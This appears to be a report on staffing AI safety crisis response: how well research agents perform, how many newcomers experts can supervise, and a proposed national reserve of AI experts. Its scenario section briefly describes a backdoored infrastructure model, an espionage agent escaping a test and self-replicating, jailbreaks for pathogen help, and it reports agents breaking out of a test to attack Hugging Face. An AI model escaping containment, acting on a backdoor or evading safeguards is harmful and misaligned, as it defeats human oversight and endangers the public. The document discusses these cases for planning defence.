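Agents do much worse when they have no score to measure their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One asked how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other asked how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data of an unexpected kind. The agents, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results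 as if reviewing for the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They rented and repaired machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors' starting ideas, but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again.

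This evidence is limited because the study covers only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own approach. A check with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results, but Kirgis and colleagues still plan to test newer models. They didn't ask any newcomers to answer the same questions, and a newcomer given six days would probably have failed too.

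The agents stopped after a weak test and claimed too much from a few failures, which are mistakes in any science. This matters to a crisis team because an experienced biologist might catch such mistakes without knowing much about language models, and could tell the agent to use the rest of its budget on a proper test. She would be less able to judge whether the question was worth asking. AI models wouldn't help her much with that either, since in the TASTE study most did no better than chance at predicting researchers' preferences. Pairing scientists from other fields with agents seems promising, but no published trial has tested it on safety research.

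### Is the bar lower or higher?

Assistants most help people who have scarce knowledge but previously couldn't do the technical part. A power grid specialist can now have an agent write the software for a test she has designed. An engineer can work in an unfamiliar programming language, like the iOS engineer who added a benchmark to Inspect Evals in three weeks. Neither has to wait until a programmer on the safety team is free.

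Junior programmers with no special knowledge probably have to meet a higher standard than before. Writing tests, fixing small bugs and running standard benchmarks used to be good first tasks because they were well specified and easy to check, which also makes them easy to give to an agent. Hiring managers told MATS in late 2025 that automation was already raising the standard for people.

An expert's time also becomes more valuable if AI lets her do more with it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, estimates from this that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' total output, although others at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, an expert who spends an hour explaining something to a newcomer gives up twice as much research as before.

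The last section described a task that would take the supervisor three hours to do, two to explain and one to check, so giving it to one newcomer saved her no time. If she can write instructions for an agent in half an hour and still needs an hour to check the result, the agent saves her an hour and a half, and there seems to be no reason to involve the newcomer.

But now the supervisor spends most of her time checking. If a newcomer can do most of that and leave her only 15 minutes of doubtful points to review, she spends 45 minutes on the task instead of 90. If teaching the newcomer to check takes her four hours, she will have saved that much time by the sixth task, which could come within the first week. These times are guesses, and she saves nothing if the newcomer misses so much that she has to check everything again.

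In the experiments on learning, people who had let an assistant do their work were worst at finding bugs. A newcomer who spends her first week having an agent complete tasks may therefore produce a lot and still be poor at checking work. She would do better to work through one small evaluation herself, using the assistant only to explain what she doesn't understand. Before she checks an agent's real work, her supervisor can give her the planted-error test from the last section, but without AI. If she misses most of the errors, she needs more practice, even if the code she has submitted is good.

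## How many newcomers can an expert supervise?

Teaching one newcomer to check an agent's work may be worth the effort within a week, but forty newcomers would all need the same few teachers. On an ordinary research project, an expert can probably take on two people in the first week, and about seven after two months, before adding another becomes a net loss. Both figures come from a simple model with guessed inputs, and they vary greatly with the kind of task.

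### Too few people to learn from

MATS held 23 interviews in late 2025, covering AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government. John Teichman did all of them and wrote the analysis. It is a synthesis of impressions, so it doesn't measure how common any of the problems are. Fewer of the interviews covered policy than technical work.

The main problem was a shortage of senior people to supervise a growing number of talented juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality drops, even if there is money to hire more. Organisations therefore mostly hire people who need little help and can set their own research agenda. To find them, they rely less on interviews or publications than on having worked with the candidate or knowing a trusted colleague who has. Newcomers from another field usually have no such colleague to vouch for them. Some larger organisations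 could have supervised more people but were held back by internal headcount limits.

Interviewees also said that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. This is acceptable for a crisis team at first, because it mostly needs supervised work. But the team can't expect to identify its next supervisors among the forty newcomers within three months, so it has to rely on the experts it already has for supervision.

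Companies mostly fill production safety roles with their own engineers. Outsiders can't easily prepare for these roles because only people at the leading companies can study how a safeguard affects a live model's other abilities.

AI tools may add to the supervisors' load. According to the interviews, juniors often accept badly designed generated code that senior engineers notice, and somebody later has to rewrite what the juniors built on it. However, a newcomer to safety may be a very experienced engineer. The interviews give a reason to prefer experienced engineers for work with coding agents, even though experienced hires at Microsoft took slightly longer than beginners to make a first contribution.

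### What forty newcomers cost

A supervisor can compare what newcomers add with what they take:

Net gain = newcomers' useful hours − (v × expert hours)

Useful hours are hours of work that the team needed and won't have to redo. Expert hours include time spent briefing newcomers, answering their questions, and reviewing and fixing their work. The exchange rate, v, is the number of newcomer hours that one expert hour is worth.

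In a survey from the winter 2023–24 programme at MATS, participants estimated how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the programme's management support, and how many productive hours that support had given them. Among those who reported extra hours, the answers imply about $690 an hour for mentors and $160 for scholars, which gives a rough value for v of a little over four. Only about 15 mentors answered, and the support had benefits besides extra hours, so the example below uses four.

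Suppose ten experts supervise four newcomers each. Each newcomer works 40 hours a week, of which 12 are useful in the first week and 30 in the eighth. Some of the repair work comes from clashes, such as two people changing the same file or marking similar answers differently. We assume that clashes between each pair of newcomers under the same expert take up an hour of her time a week. All these figures are guesses.

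| Hours for the whole team | Week one | Week eight |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers' useful work | 480 | 1,200 |
| Experts: briefing | 40 | 10 |
| Experts: questions | 40 | 10 |
| Experts: review | 20 | 20 |
| Experts: repairing individual mistakes | 20 | 10 |
| Experts: sorting out clashes | 60 | 60 |
| All expert hours | 180 | 110 |
| Their value in newcomer hours | 720 | 440 |
| Net gain | −240 | +760 |

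The team loses the equivalent of 240 newcomer hours in the first week. If the weekly result improves by the same amount each week, the team makes up its losses during the fifth week. With only 20 newcomers, it would break even after four weeks, but its net gain after eight weeks would be 1,280 hours, compared with 2,080 for the larger group. So the right number depends partly on how long the team expects the emergency to last.

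Clashes between newcomers determine when adding another does harm, because the number of pairs who could clash grows faster than the number of people. Two newcomers make one pair, four make six, and eight make 28. In week one, a second newcomer adds 12 useful hours but takes three hours of the expert's time, which are worth 12 useful hours, so the team breaks even. A third takes four expert hours, worth 16, and leaves the team worse off. By week eight, a seventh newcomer adds 30 useful hours and takes expert time worth 28, while an eighth takes expert time worth 32.

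The model's figures for expert time are at least plausible. In the model, each newcomer takes 4.5 expert hours in week one and 2.75 in week eight, including a share of the briefing. At MATS, scholars estimated that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week, and an average of three, communicating with each of them. The programme had 63 scholars and just over 20 mentors, or about three scholars per mentor, but these scholars had passed a demanding selection process. Of the mentors, 95% said that another scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. Most had still asked for more scholars than they got, so they apparently thought an extra scholar was worth the time.

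### How the task moves the limit

The table shows how many newcomers per expert it takes for the last one added to make the team worse off when one or two assumptions change. It leaves out the shared briefing, which takes the same time however many people attend.

| Change | Week one | Week eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | Third | Eighth |
| Acceptance tests halve the individual help each person needs | Fourth | Ninth |
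| Separate tasks cut each clash to 15 minutes | Sixth | Fifteenth, when the expert runs out of hours |
| Both | Tenth | Seventeenth, when the expert runs out of hours |
| Work is hard to check, which doubles individual help | First | Seventh |
| Newcomers wait for access and do only 4 useful hours in week one | First | Eighth |
| An expert hour is worth eight newcomer hours | First | Fourth |

Separating the tasks raises the limit more than making them easier to check does. Nine people editing the same program will constantly get in one another's way, however good its tests are, but they seldom will if each audits a different batch of labels against the same answer key. If the tasks are both separate and easier to check, a group of nine would still gain 20 hours in its first week after the expert has spent four hours briefing them.

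The last row applies to the start of a crisis, when an expert may be the only person who understands what the new model is doing. If her time is worth twice as much as usual, she shouldn't take even one newcomer for ordinary work that week. AI agents can raise the value of her time in the same way.

### What research managers do

Many mentoring programmes put an intermediary between the expert and the newcomers. MATS calls these people research managers and first tried the role with one mentor's scholars, those of Ethan Perez. Once a week, the manager asked each scholar how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether they needed more computing power or had any feedback for Perez. The manager then sent Perez a short report. Perez said these reports gave him almost all the value of his one-to-one check-ins.

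The division of work between mentors and managers has since become sharper. *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months* describes participants meeting their mentor for half an hour a week to discuss only research, while the manager handles everything else, from missed goals to quarrels. MATS's *Summer 2026* promises fellows at least an hour a week with a mentor. It lists 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so a crisis team with four newcomers per expert would have far more people for each expert to supervise.

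It is hard to tell how much the managers help. In the 2023–24 survey, the median scholar credited them with ten extra productive hours over ten weeks and a 10% increase in work done. But ten hours is 2.5% of ten full-time weeks. Better decisions might explain the difference, since a scholar who drops a bad plan early gets more done without working longer. Or the scholars may have been guessing. Later scholars put the gain at 18% on average, according to MATS Research. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, points out that with about six scholars per manager, an 18% gain would equal the work of one more scholar, but he calls the figures plausible rather than obviously right.

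How much expert time a manager saves matters more to a crisis team, but the evidence for this benefit is weaker. The median mentor at MATS saved four hours over the ten weeks and the average was about nine, which is less than an hour a week. More than half the mentors said they would probably not have done the manager's work themselves, so the managers mostly gave scholars help they would not otherwise have had.

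Programmes also differ on how many people one manager can look after. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a three-month post managing 15 to 20 mentees in five groups, each with its own mentor. *Service Offerings*, from the cancer research centre UNC Lineberger, limits a project manager to about three researchers, but those managers spend 8 to 24 hours a week on each study. Forty newcomers might therefore need anywhere from two managers to more than a dozen. Starting with about five seems reasonable if the managers coordinate the work and leave the research decisions to the experts.

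### Should managers come before researchers?

In the example, adding five more engineers would increase the first week's loss from 240 hours to 300. Suppose the team instead adds five coordinators, who answer half the questions and prevent two-thirds of the clashes. They save the experts 60 hours, but the experts spend 10 hours briefing them. The loss falls to 40 hours.

This result depends on whether the coordinators can answer questions themselves. If they pass every question on and prevent no clashes, they only add the time their briefing takes, and the loss grows to 280 hours. If they save each expert just one hour that week, close to the average that MATS's mentors reported, the time saved only makes up for the briefing. But MATS's scholars mostly had separate projects, so their managers had fewer clashes to prevent than a crisis team's would.

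People who know the field often argue for recruiting generalists, meaning people who can run projects, teams and organisations. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) reports that Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, thinks project managers, people managers and executive coaches can make excellent research managers without being great researchers, though they need some familiarity with the research. He also thinks someone who has managed and grown a team of more than 30 could help a safety organisation a great deal without much direct experience of AI. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* cites two surveys in which organisations named senior management and operations as the hardest roles to fill.

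These sources are less independent than they look. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reviews three years of posts about hiring and reaches similar conclusions, but warns that much of the material comes from a few people, especially Kidd and MATS. (The review also shows what a generalist can do with help. Its author had been in the field for four months, on a full-time fellowship with a mentor, and thanks ten people for their feedback.)

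Despite the shortage of managers, not every good manager is suitable. 80,000 Hours explains that senior staff have to set priorities, which requires knowledge that takes time to absorb, and that busy colleagues are reluctant to teach it. According to anecdotes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many generalist vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. MATS Research thinks that even research managers need a technical background, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager in 2023–24 suggested that their manager could use more research experience.

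The two sides mostly have different jobs in mind. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that organisations can usually hire finance and legal staff from outside, while managing a programme or its people usually takes knowledge of the field. 80,000 Hours likewise expects a lower bar for clearly defined work such as building personnel or IT systems. A crisis team could therefore bring in a contracts specialist and a few project managers before most of the engineers. These early hires could spend the first days arranging accounts and tracking who is doing what, while someone who knows the research decides which projects get people. In its *Research Manager* job advertisement, MATS similarly asks for both two to five years' experience in areas such as project management, mentoring or research, and familiarity with the basic ideas of catastrophic AI risk.

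### Designing the roles

A newcomer should get a fixed assignment with an acceptance test, and one expert who has the final say on it. Some fellows at MATS hear dozens of project pitches and get about a week to try projects out before they choose. That may suit a three-month fellowship, but forty people would spend a total of 1,600 hours choosing. One stream, on defensive cybersecurity, assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. When fellows choose from pitches, each project has a primary mentor who makes the main decisions, even if other mentors help, and that arrangement is worth copying.

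Newcomers should probably work in pairs. If two people share a task and resolve their own conflicts, an expert with four newcomers has one boundary between tasks to watch instead of six. In the example, this would save the ten experts 50 hours in the first week, so pairs would be worthwhile even if newcomers got a third less useful work done. Neel Nanda's trainees at MATS spent a two-week research sprint in pairs, and the pairs he accepted continued with the same projects. Nobody compared them with people working alone. In *Impact Scholars Supervisors*, Neuromatch asks supervisors in a research programme outside AI safety for ten hours a month per group, or about 2.3 hours a week, which is roughly what a MATS mentor spent on a single scholar.

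Newcomers should send all questions through one channel, which a manager reads first. She answers what she can, sends the rest to one expert, and adds each answer to a handbook. 80,000 Hours recommends a ticketing system or handbook that works as well for a thousand questions as for ten. But people may not ask if the person who reads their questions also decides whether they stay. MATS found that scholars sometimes hid problems from their mentors for this reason, so the manager shouldn't also rate the newcomers. She also has to answer quickly. Some MATS mentors aim to reply within two days, but a two-day wait would take up nearly half of a newcomer's first week.

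Newcomers can get more access as they pass their acceptance tests. They might begin with public models and made-up data, then get read-only copies of real data, and later propose code changes that a staff member must approve. The interviewees at MATS wanted fellows to practise on large shared codebases in a similar way, but there seems to be no evidence yet on whether this speeds them up. Most newcomers would not get access to the live safeguards within three months, and the team should tell them so at the start.

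The team also needs to decide early who should change tasks or leave. Nanda admitted 30 people to a month of training and kept 10, mainly based on their work in the sprint. Some organisations told MATS that they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people but produce less research. Others wanted mentors to rate each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence on a standard form. A crisis team can simply record how long each expert spends on each person. The team can then see, for example, that someone who did 20 useful hours of work in the third week but took six hours of an expert's time left it the equivalent of four hours behind.

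One bad week could just mean the assignment was badly written, so the team should usually try a different task first. An engineer who keeps breaking a shared program may do well with a separate tool, and a scientist who struggles with code may be good at finding errors in other people's results. If the second task also takes more of the expert's time than the work is worth after a week or two, the team should let the person go so the expert can return to her own work.

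## What should a reserve pool contain?

A team that signs up, trains and sorts strangers during an emergency takes its experts away from their work when it needs them most. It could do much of this beforehand by forming a reserve pool, a list of people who have prepared and agreed to come when called. The pool should contain specialists who need only a contract and a briefing, engineers and scientists who have practised with the actual tools, and experienced safety researchers who keep up with new models. The number of other members who can do useful work will probably depend on how many safety researchers turn up.

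### A plan for a National AI Reserve Corps

The most detailed proposal is *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, published by the think tank IAPS in November 2025. It examines how the US government could bring in outside experts within days or weeks. Drawing on interviews with people in government, industry, universities and nonprofits, it concludes that most of the expertise is outside government and that the government's own teams are small and overextended.

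The full text, hosted by the Institute for Law & AI, describes seven crises that are plausible within two to five years. Two involve defence. In one, a company's model works out secret details of American satellite coverage from public sources. In the other, a military warning system raises alarms based on bad data and bypasses the rule that two analysts must verify them. Two more involve cyberattacks. In one, a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model that helps run infrastructure. In the other, an American AI agent for espionage escapes from a test and copies itself across networks. In the last three, hackers publish the stolen weights of a model that is good at biological design, an attacker uses a jailbroken model to make a pathogen, and a drug company's AI agent designs a toxic compound and looks for people to put it in a reservoir.

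O'Brien and colleagues started from practitioners' suggestions and don't say how likely each crisis is. A milder version of the escape happened eight months later, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

They also sort experts into eight categories and list the ones each crisis needs. The table counts how often each category appears in those lists. The last column is a judgment based on the evidence in earlier sections.

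| Category of talent | Crises that need it, out of seven | What a prepared newcomer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | 7 | Run established tests and read transcripts |
| Foundational research and safety engineering | 6 | Carry out experiments that a researcher has specified |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | 4 | Trace messages between agents |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | 4 | Build stand-alone tools that track what a system is doing |
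| Adversarial defence | 4 | Check which accounts can reach the weights |
| Data integrity and forensics | 4 | Search logs for signs that an expert has described |
| Systems safety and risk governance | 1 | Compare a company's controls with a written standard |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | 0 | Try known jailbreaks on other models |

Every crisis needs evaluators, so a pool that can offer only one kind of training should probably choose evaluation. The zero in the last row is odd, because that category covers jailbreaks and one of the seven crises starts with a jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues offer the categories only as a starting point, and an agency that recruited strictly by these lists would leave out people it needs.

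### Why the government can't just hire people when it needs them

O'Brien and colleagues found three promising ways to bring in outsiders, each with a serious limitation. An agency can borrow someone under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and share the cost with their employer, unless the employer is a for-profit company, which rules out the leading AI developers. Agencies can appoint company staff as experts or consultants, who may not do work that regular employees already do. Schedule A allows a wider range of work but has no way to share the cost. Even these expedited routes routinely take three to six months.

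Security clearances can take longer. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret one with access to the most restricted material can take six months to over a year. Only US citizens can get either, which excludes many AI experts who live in America. Past drug use can also disqualify people or put them off applying.

The proposed National AI Reserve Corps would vet its members in advance, so they would already have clearances when called. They would also train together regularly. Once called, they would become Special Government Employees, a legal status for short-term service, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security or the standards agency NIST could run the corps.

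The contract-based alternative requires less to be set up from scratch. Agencies would identify existing contractors with relevant experts, add crisis clauses to future contracts, and pay some experts a retainer to be available immediately, which O'Brien and colleagues call a "zero-hour" arrangement. An agency could also sign a framework contract with several suppliers and then order specific work from them quickly, although the framework contract itself takes a long time to set up. O'Brien and colleagues think contracts would avoid some of the hiring barriers but probably wouldn't fill every gap.

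Contracts seem to suit a chemist who will mark answers for a week. The corps makes more sense for a researcher who needs a clearance and has to work alongside officials. But both are mainly ways to reach people who are already AI security experts. They would shorten the wait for a contract or a clearance, but an engineer from a bank would also need training.

### What has the US government done?

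The US has ordered something similar. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days, until 3 October, to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of people from outside government. Because the office only has to begin efforts by then, it could meet the deadline without recruiting anybody.

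The order leaves out almost everything that O'Brien and colleagues specified. It doesn't specify the reserve's size, its members' legal status or pay, any training, or how fast members should be able to start. It defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again in its public text, though a classified annex may. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "top non-governmental experts", which suggests that the government isn't planning to prepare newcomers.

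Lawyers and military commentators noticed the gaps within days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) asks on what terms the government could use companies' staff and confidential knowledge, and whether taking part might become an unofficial condition of winning contracts. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls the idea "novel and untested" and predicts problems with clearances, intellectual property and private-sector pay.

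By late November 2026 the government didn't seem to have announced any members or rules for the reserve. Two other schemes have similar names or aims, but neither is a reserve. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, brings officials together and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, also runs the personnel office that has to set up the reserve (MeriTalk, *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The US Tech Force is a two-year programme (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*), so its engineers already have other work when a crisis begins. No other government appears to have adopted or formally rejected a reserve of this kind.

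### Who needs what preparation?

The table divides a pool by how much preparation people need. A safety institute or a nonprofit could use the same division without waiting for a government.

| | Specialists | Trained testers | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Biologists, chemists, skilled attackers, project managers, lawyers, former congressional fellows | Engineers and scientists from other fields | People who already design evaluations or safety experiments |
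| Preparation | A contract and a short briefing | A week's course, then a drill every three months on current tools | A day every three months with the newest models and recent incidents |
| Test of readiness | A sample of the real work, such as marking 20 answers that another biologist has marked | Reproduce a known score, then find planted errors without AI | Specify an experiment that two testers can run from the written instructions |
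| Access to arrange | Confidentiality agreement, declaration of interests | The same, plus a background check and accounts on the testing system | The same, plus their employer's consent, a clearance if needed, and terms for using unreleased models |
| First assignment | Write down what an attacker would find hardest | Test an older model and compare the result with its published score | Decide what to test and which results would change the advice |

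Specialists prepare so little because their value comes from their own profession. Teaching a virologist to install testing software would waste her time if an engineer can sit beside her and do it. But the organisers still have to check whether she can mark answers consistently, since a famous virologist may be careless or may never have worked with the relevant kind of virus.

The one-week length of the testers' course is a guess, though ARENA also spends a week on evaluations. The drills matter because people forget commands they never use, and because the tools and their rules change, as happened with Inspect Evals in 2026.

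Researchers don't need to learn how to design an experiment, but someone who spent the past year on theory may not know how the latest agents cheat. Their test checks whether they can both do the work and hand it over to others. If two trained testers can't start work from a researcher's instructions, she may still be an excellent scientist, but the team should give her a research problem of her own instead of a group to supervise.

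Once a year, the organisers should also ring everyone on a Friday and ask who could start on Monday. The answers will be too optimistic, because people say yes more readily in a drill than when they have to leave a job for a month. Even so, anyone who misses two calls in a row shouldn't count towards the total.

### Two hundred people for four weeks

Suppose users publish a jailbreak for a new model, and the model then seems to give expert help with making pathogens. The government has a pool of 200 people and wants to know within four weeks how much the model really helps, whether the company's fix works, and whether other models have the same weakness.

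All the numbers in this example are illustrative. We assume that a third of the researchers and 60% of everyone else come. One researcher can guide six testers or security engineers if their tasks are separate and easy to check, which is within the first-week limit from the last section's model. Biologists and attackers need less guidance, so one researcher can guide twelve of them. The managers and policy staff report to the government office that called the pool.

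| Role | On the list | Preparation in year one, hours each | Total hours | Likely to come | Researchers needed to guide them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 45 | 24 | 1,080 | 15 | – |
| Testers | 65 | 60 | 3,900 | 39 | 6.5 |
| Security engineers | 25 | 30 | 750 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Biologists and chemists | 25 | 6 | 150 | 15 | 1.25 |
| Skilled attackers | 15 | 6 | 90 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Project managers | 15 | 12 | 180 | 9 | – |
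| Policy and legal staff | 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 | – |
| Total | 200 | – | 6,210 | 108 | 11 |

Eleven of the 15 researchers guide others, which leaves four to choose the tests and decide what the results mean. In the first week, the managers hand out work and the security engineers check that the test machines can't reach anything else. The biologists record their predictions while the testers reproduce older models' scores. In the second week, the testers run the new model and several competitors, and the attackers try to get past the company's fix. The biologists then mark a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the researchers look for better ways to bring out what each model can do. The last week is for repeating doubtful results and writing the advice with the policy staff.

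The weakest assumption is that a third of the researchers will come. If only a fifth came, there would be nine. If two of them chose the tests and interpreted the results, the other seven could guide all the security engineers, biologists and attackers, but only 15 of the 39 testers. The remaining 24 testers would each have spent 60 hours preparing, with nobody to guide them.

Testers are easier to find than researchers, but a list filled with testers would have too few researchers to guide them. With 30 researchers and 80 testers on the list, ten researchers and 48 testers would come. Two researchers would take charge of the tests, and the other eight could guide only 21 testers, compared with 39 in the pool above. It would be better to train fewer testers and spend the effort on getting researchers' employers to agree in advance.

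The right mix also depends on the crisis. If hackers had published the model's weights, users could remove its safeguards themselves, so paying nine attackers to get past them would achieve little. The team would need more people to check other companies' security. It should therefore record each member's skills and call only the people whose skills the crisis requires.

### Would the best people come?

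An AI emergency will make safety researchers valuable to everyone at once, including the companies that employ them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that employers may refuse to lend staff during a crisis, and propose paying reservists and protecting their jobs. Job protection would stop a company from sacking a researcher who leaves for a month, but it wouldn't make her want to go. If the crisis involves her own company's model, she may do more good by staying.

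She could still answer questions by telephone. In the last section's example, a newcomer took about four and a half hours of an expert's time in the first week, so a researcher who offered an hour a day could support roughly one person. Planning for that is more realistic than counting her as a full-time supervisor. The pool should also include researchers at universities and nonprofits, whose employers may find it easier to spare them.

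The same few researchers may also be on several lists. O'Brien and colleagues warn that agencies without shared, up-to-date information could compete for the same people in a crisis. If 20 of the 45 researchers in the example had also promised their time to another agency, the pool could lose half of its expected 15.

Specialists and testers should be easier to get, because an AI emergency doesn't necessarily make a bank or a chemistry department busier. Interest in government service also seems high. The director of the Tech Talent Project, which recruits technologists for government, said in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent* that the project has heard from about 11,000 interested people. She added that agencies lose candidates to other jobs because hiring and security checks take so long. A pool could let agencies do those checks while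 people are still in their old jobs.

### Shares, secrets and outdated training

Many AI experts own shares or options in the companies whose models they would test. Federal rules may require them to sell these holdings even for a few weeks' work, and restrictions after they leave could interfere with their later jobs. O'Brien and colleagues say the rules serve a vital purpose but consider them a major barrier to short service.

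The Tech Force faced the same problem when it planned to borrow about 100 managers from technology companies. According to Jacobs's *The Trump administration wants Silicon Valley to fix federal tech*, Kupor said the government was finalising ethics rules to let these managers keep their stock options. Such rules make recruitment easier but don't remove the conflict of interest. Someone with shares in the company under test could gain from a mild report, and someone with shares in a competitor could gain from a harsh one. A pool can still use both to explain how a system works or to build tools, but people without a financial interest should choose the tests and write the conclusions. This is another reason to recruit university researchers and to ask about shareholdings before a crisis.

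Readers may also reasonably doubt that anyone can prepare for a model that doesn't exist yet. O'Brien and colleagues argue that rapid change is a reason to have a reserve, because the people with the most current knowledge mostly work outside government and keep it current in their ordinary jobs. This is a good answer for researchers at AI companies, but not for testers, who spend their days on other work.

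For testers, the course should focus on skills that stay useful when models change, such as keeping tuning questions separate from final ones, calculating the uncertainty in a score and noticing when a transcript doesn't support its summary. The quarterly drills can cover the current model and software. In the example, drills are 20 of each tester's 60 hours, so a new model makes at most about a third of the training out of date.

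### Or hire permanent staff?

The money might do more good if the government hired people permanently. In the example, paying members $100 an hour for their first year's preparation would cost $621,000. Four permanent staff to run the pool, at the Tech Force's top salary of $200,000, would add $800,000. For the total of about $1.4 million, the government could instead employ seven specialists at the same salary. (This leaves out offices, benefits and background checks, as well as about $1.7 million to pay the 108 people who come for four weeks.)

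Seven specialists would provide about 12,600 hours of work a year, whether or not there was a crisis, and some of that work might prevent one. The pool would provide about 17,300 hours each time the government called it. If that happened once every ten years, an hour of the pool's help would have to be worth about seven ordinary hours for the pool to be the better buy. It could easily be worth that much if the government has to decide within four weeks whether to restrict a dangerous model, but probably not if most emergencies require ten people instead of a hundred.

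O'Brien and colleagues reply that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive, and probably impossible under federal pay limits. They add that a reserve lets the government choose different skills as threats change. These are good arguments against a permanent staff of hundreds but weaker ones against hiring seven, and O'Brien and colleagues themselves describe permanent capacity as important.

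A government could also use a reserve as an excuse to cut its own staff. By June 2026 the federal government had lost about 16,700 more technology workers than it had hired under the Trump administration, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026), and was relying on short tours of duty to rebuild. But a reserve can't replace the permanent staff who work with it. Somebody has to know which biologist to call, keep the test machines working between crises and tell the minister what a score means after the reservists leave. Hiring managers in government often don't know enough to do even the first of these. The four permanent staff in the example should therefore come first, and they could start with a list of 20 people and one drill before anyone pays for 200.
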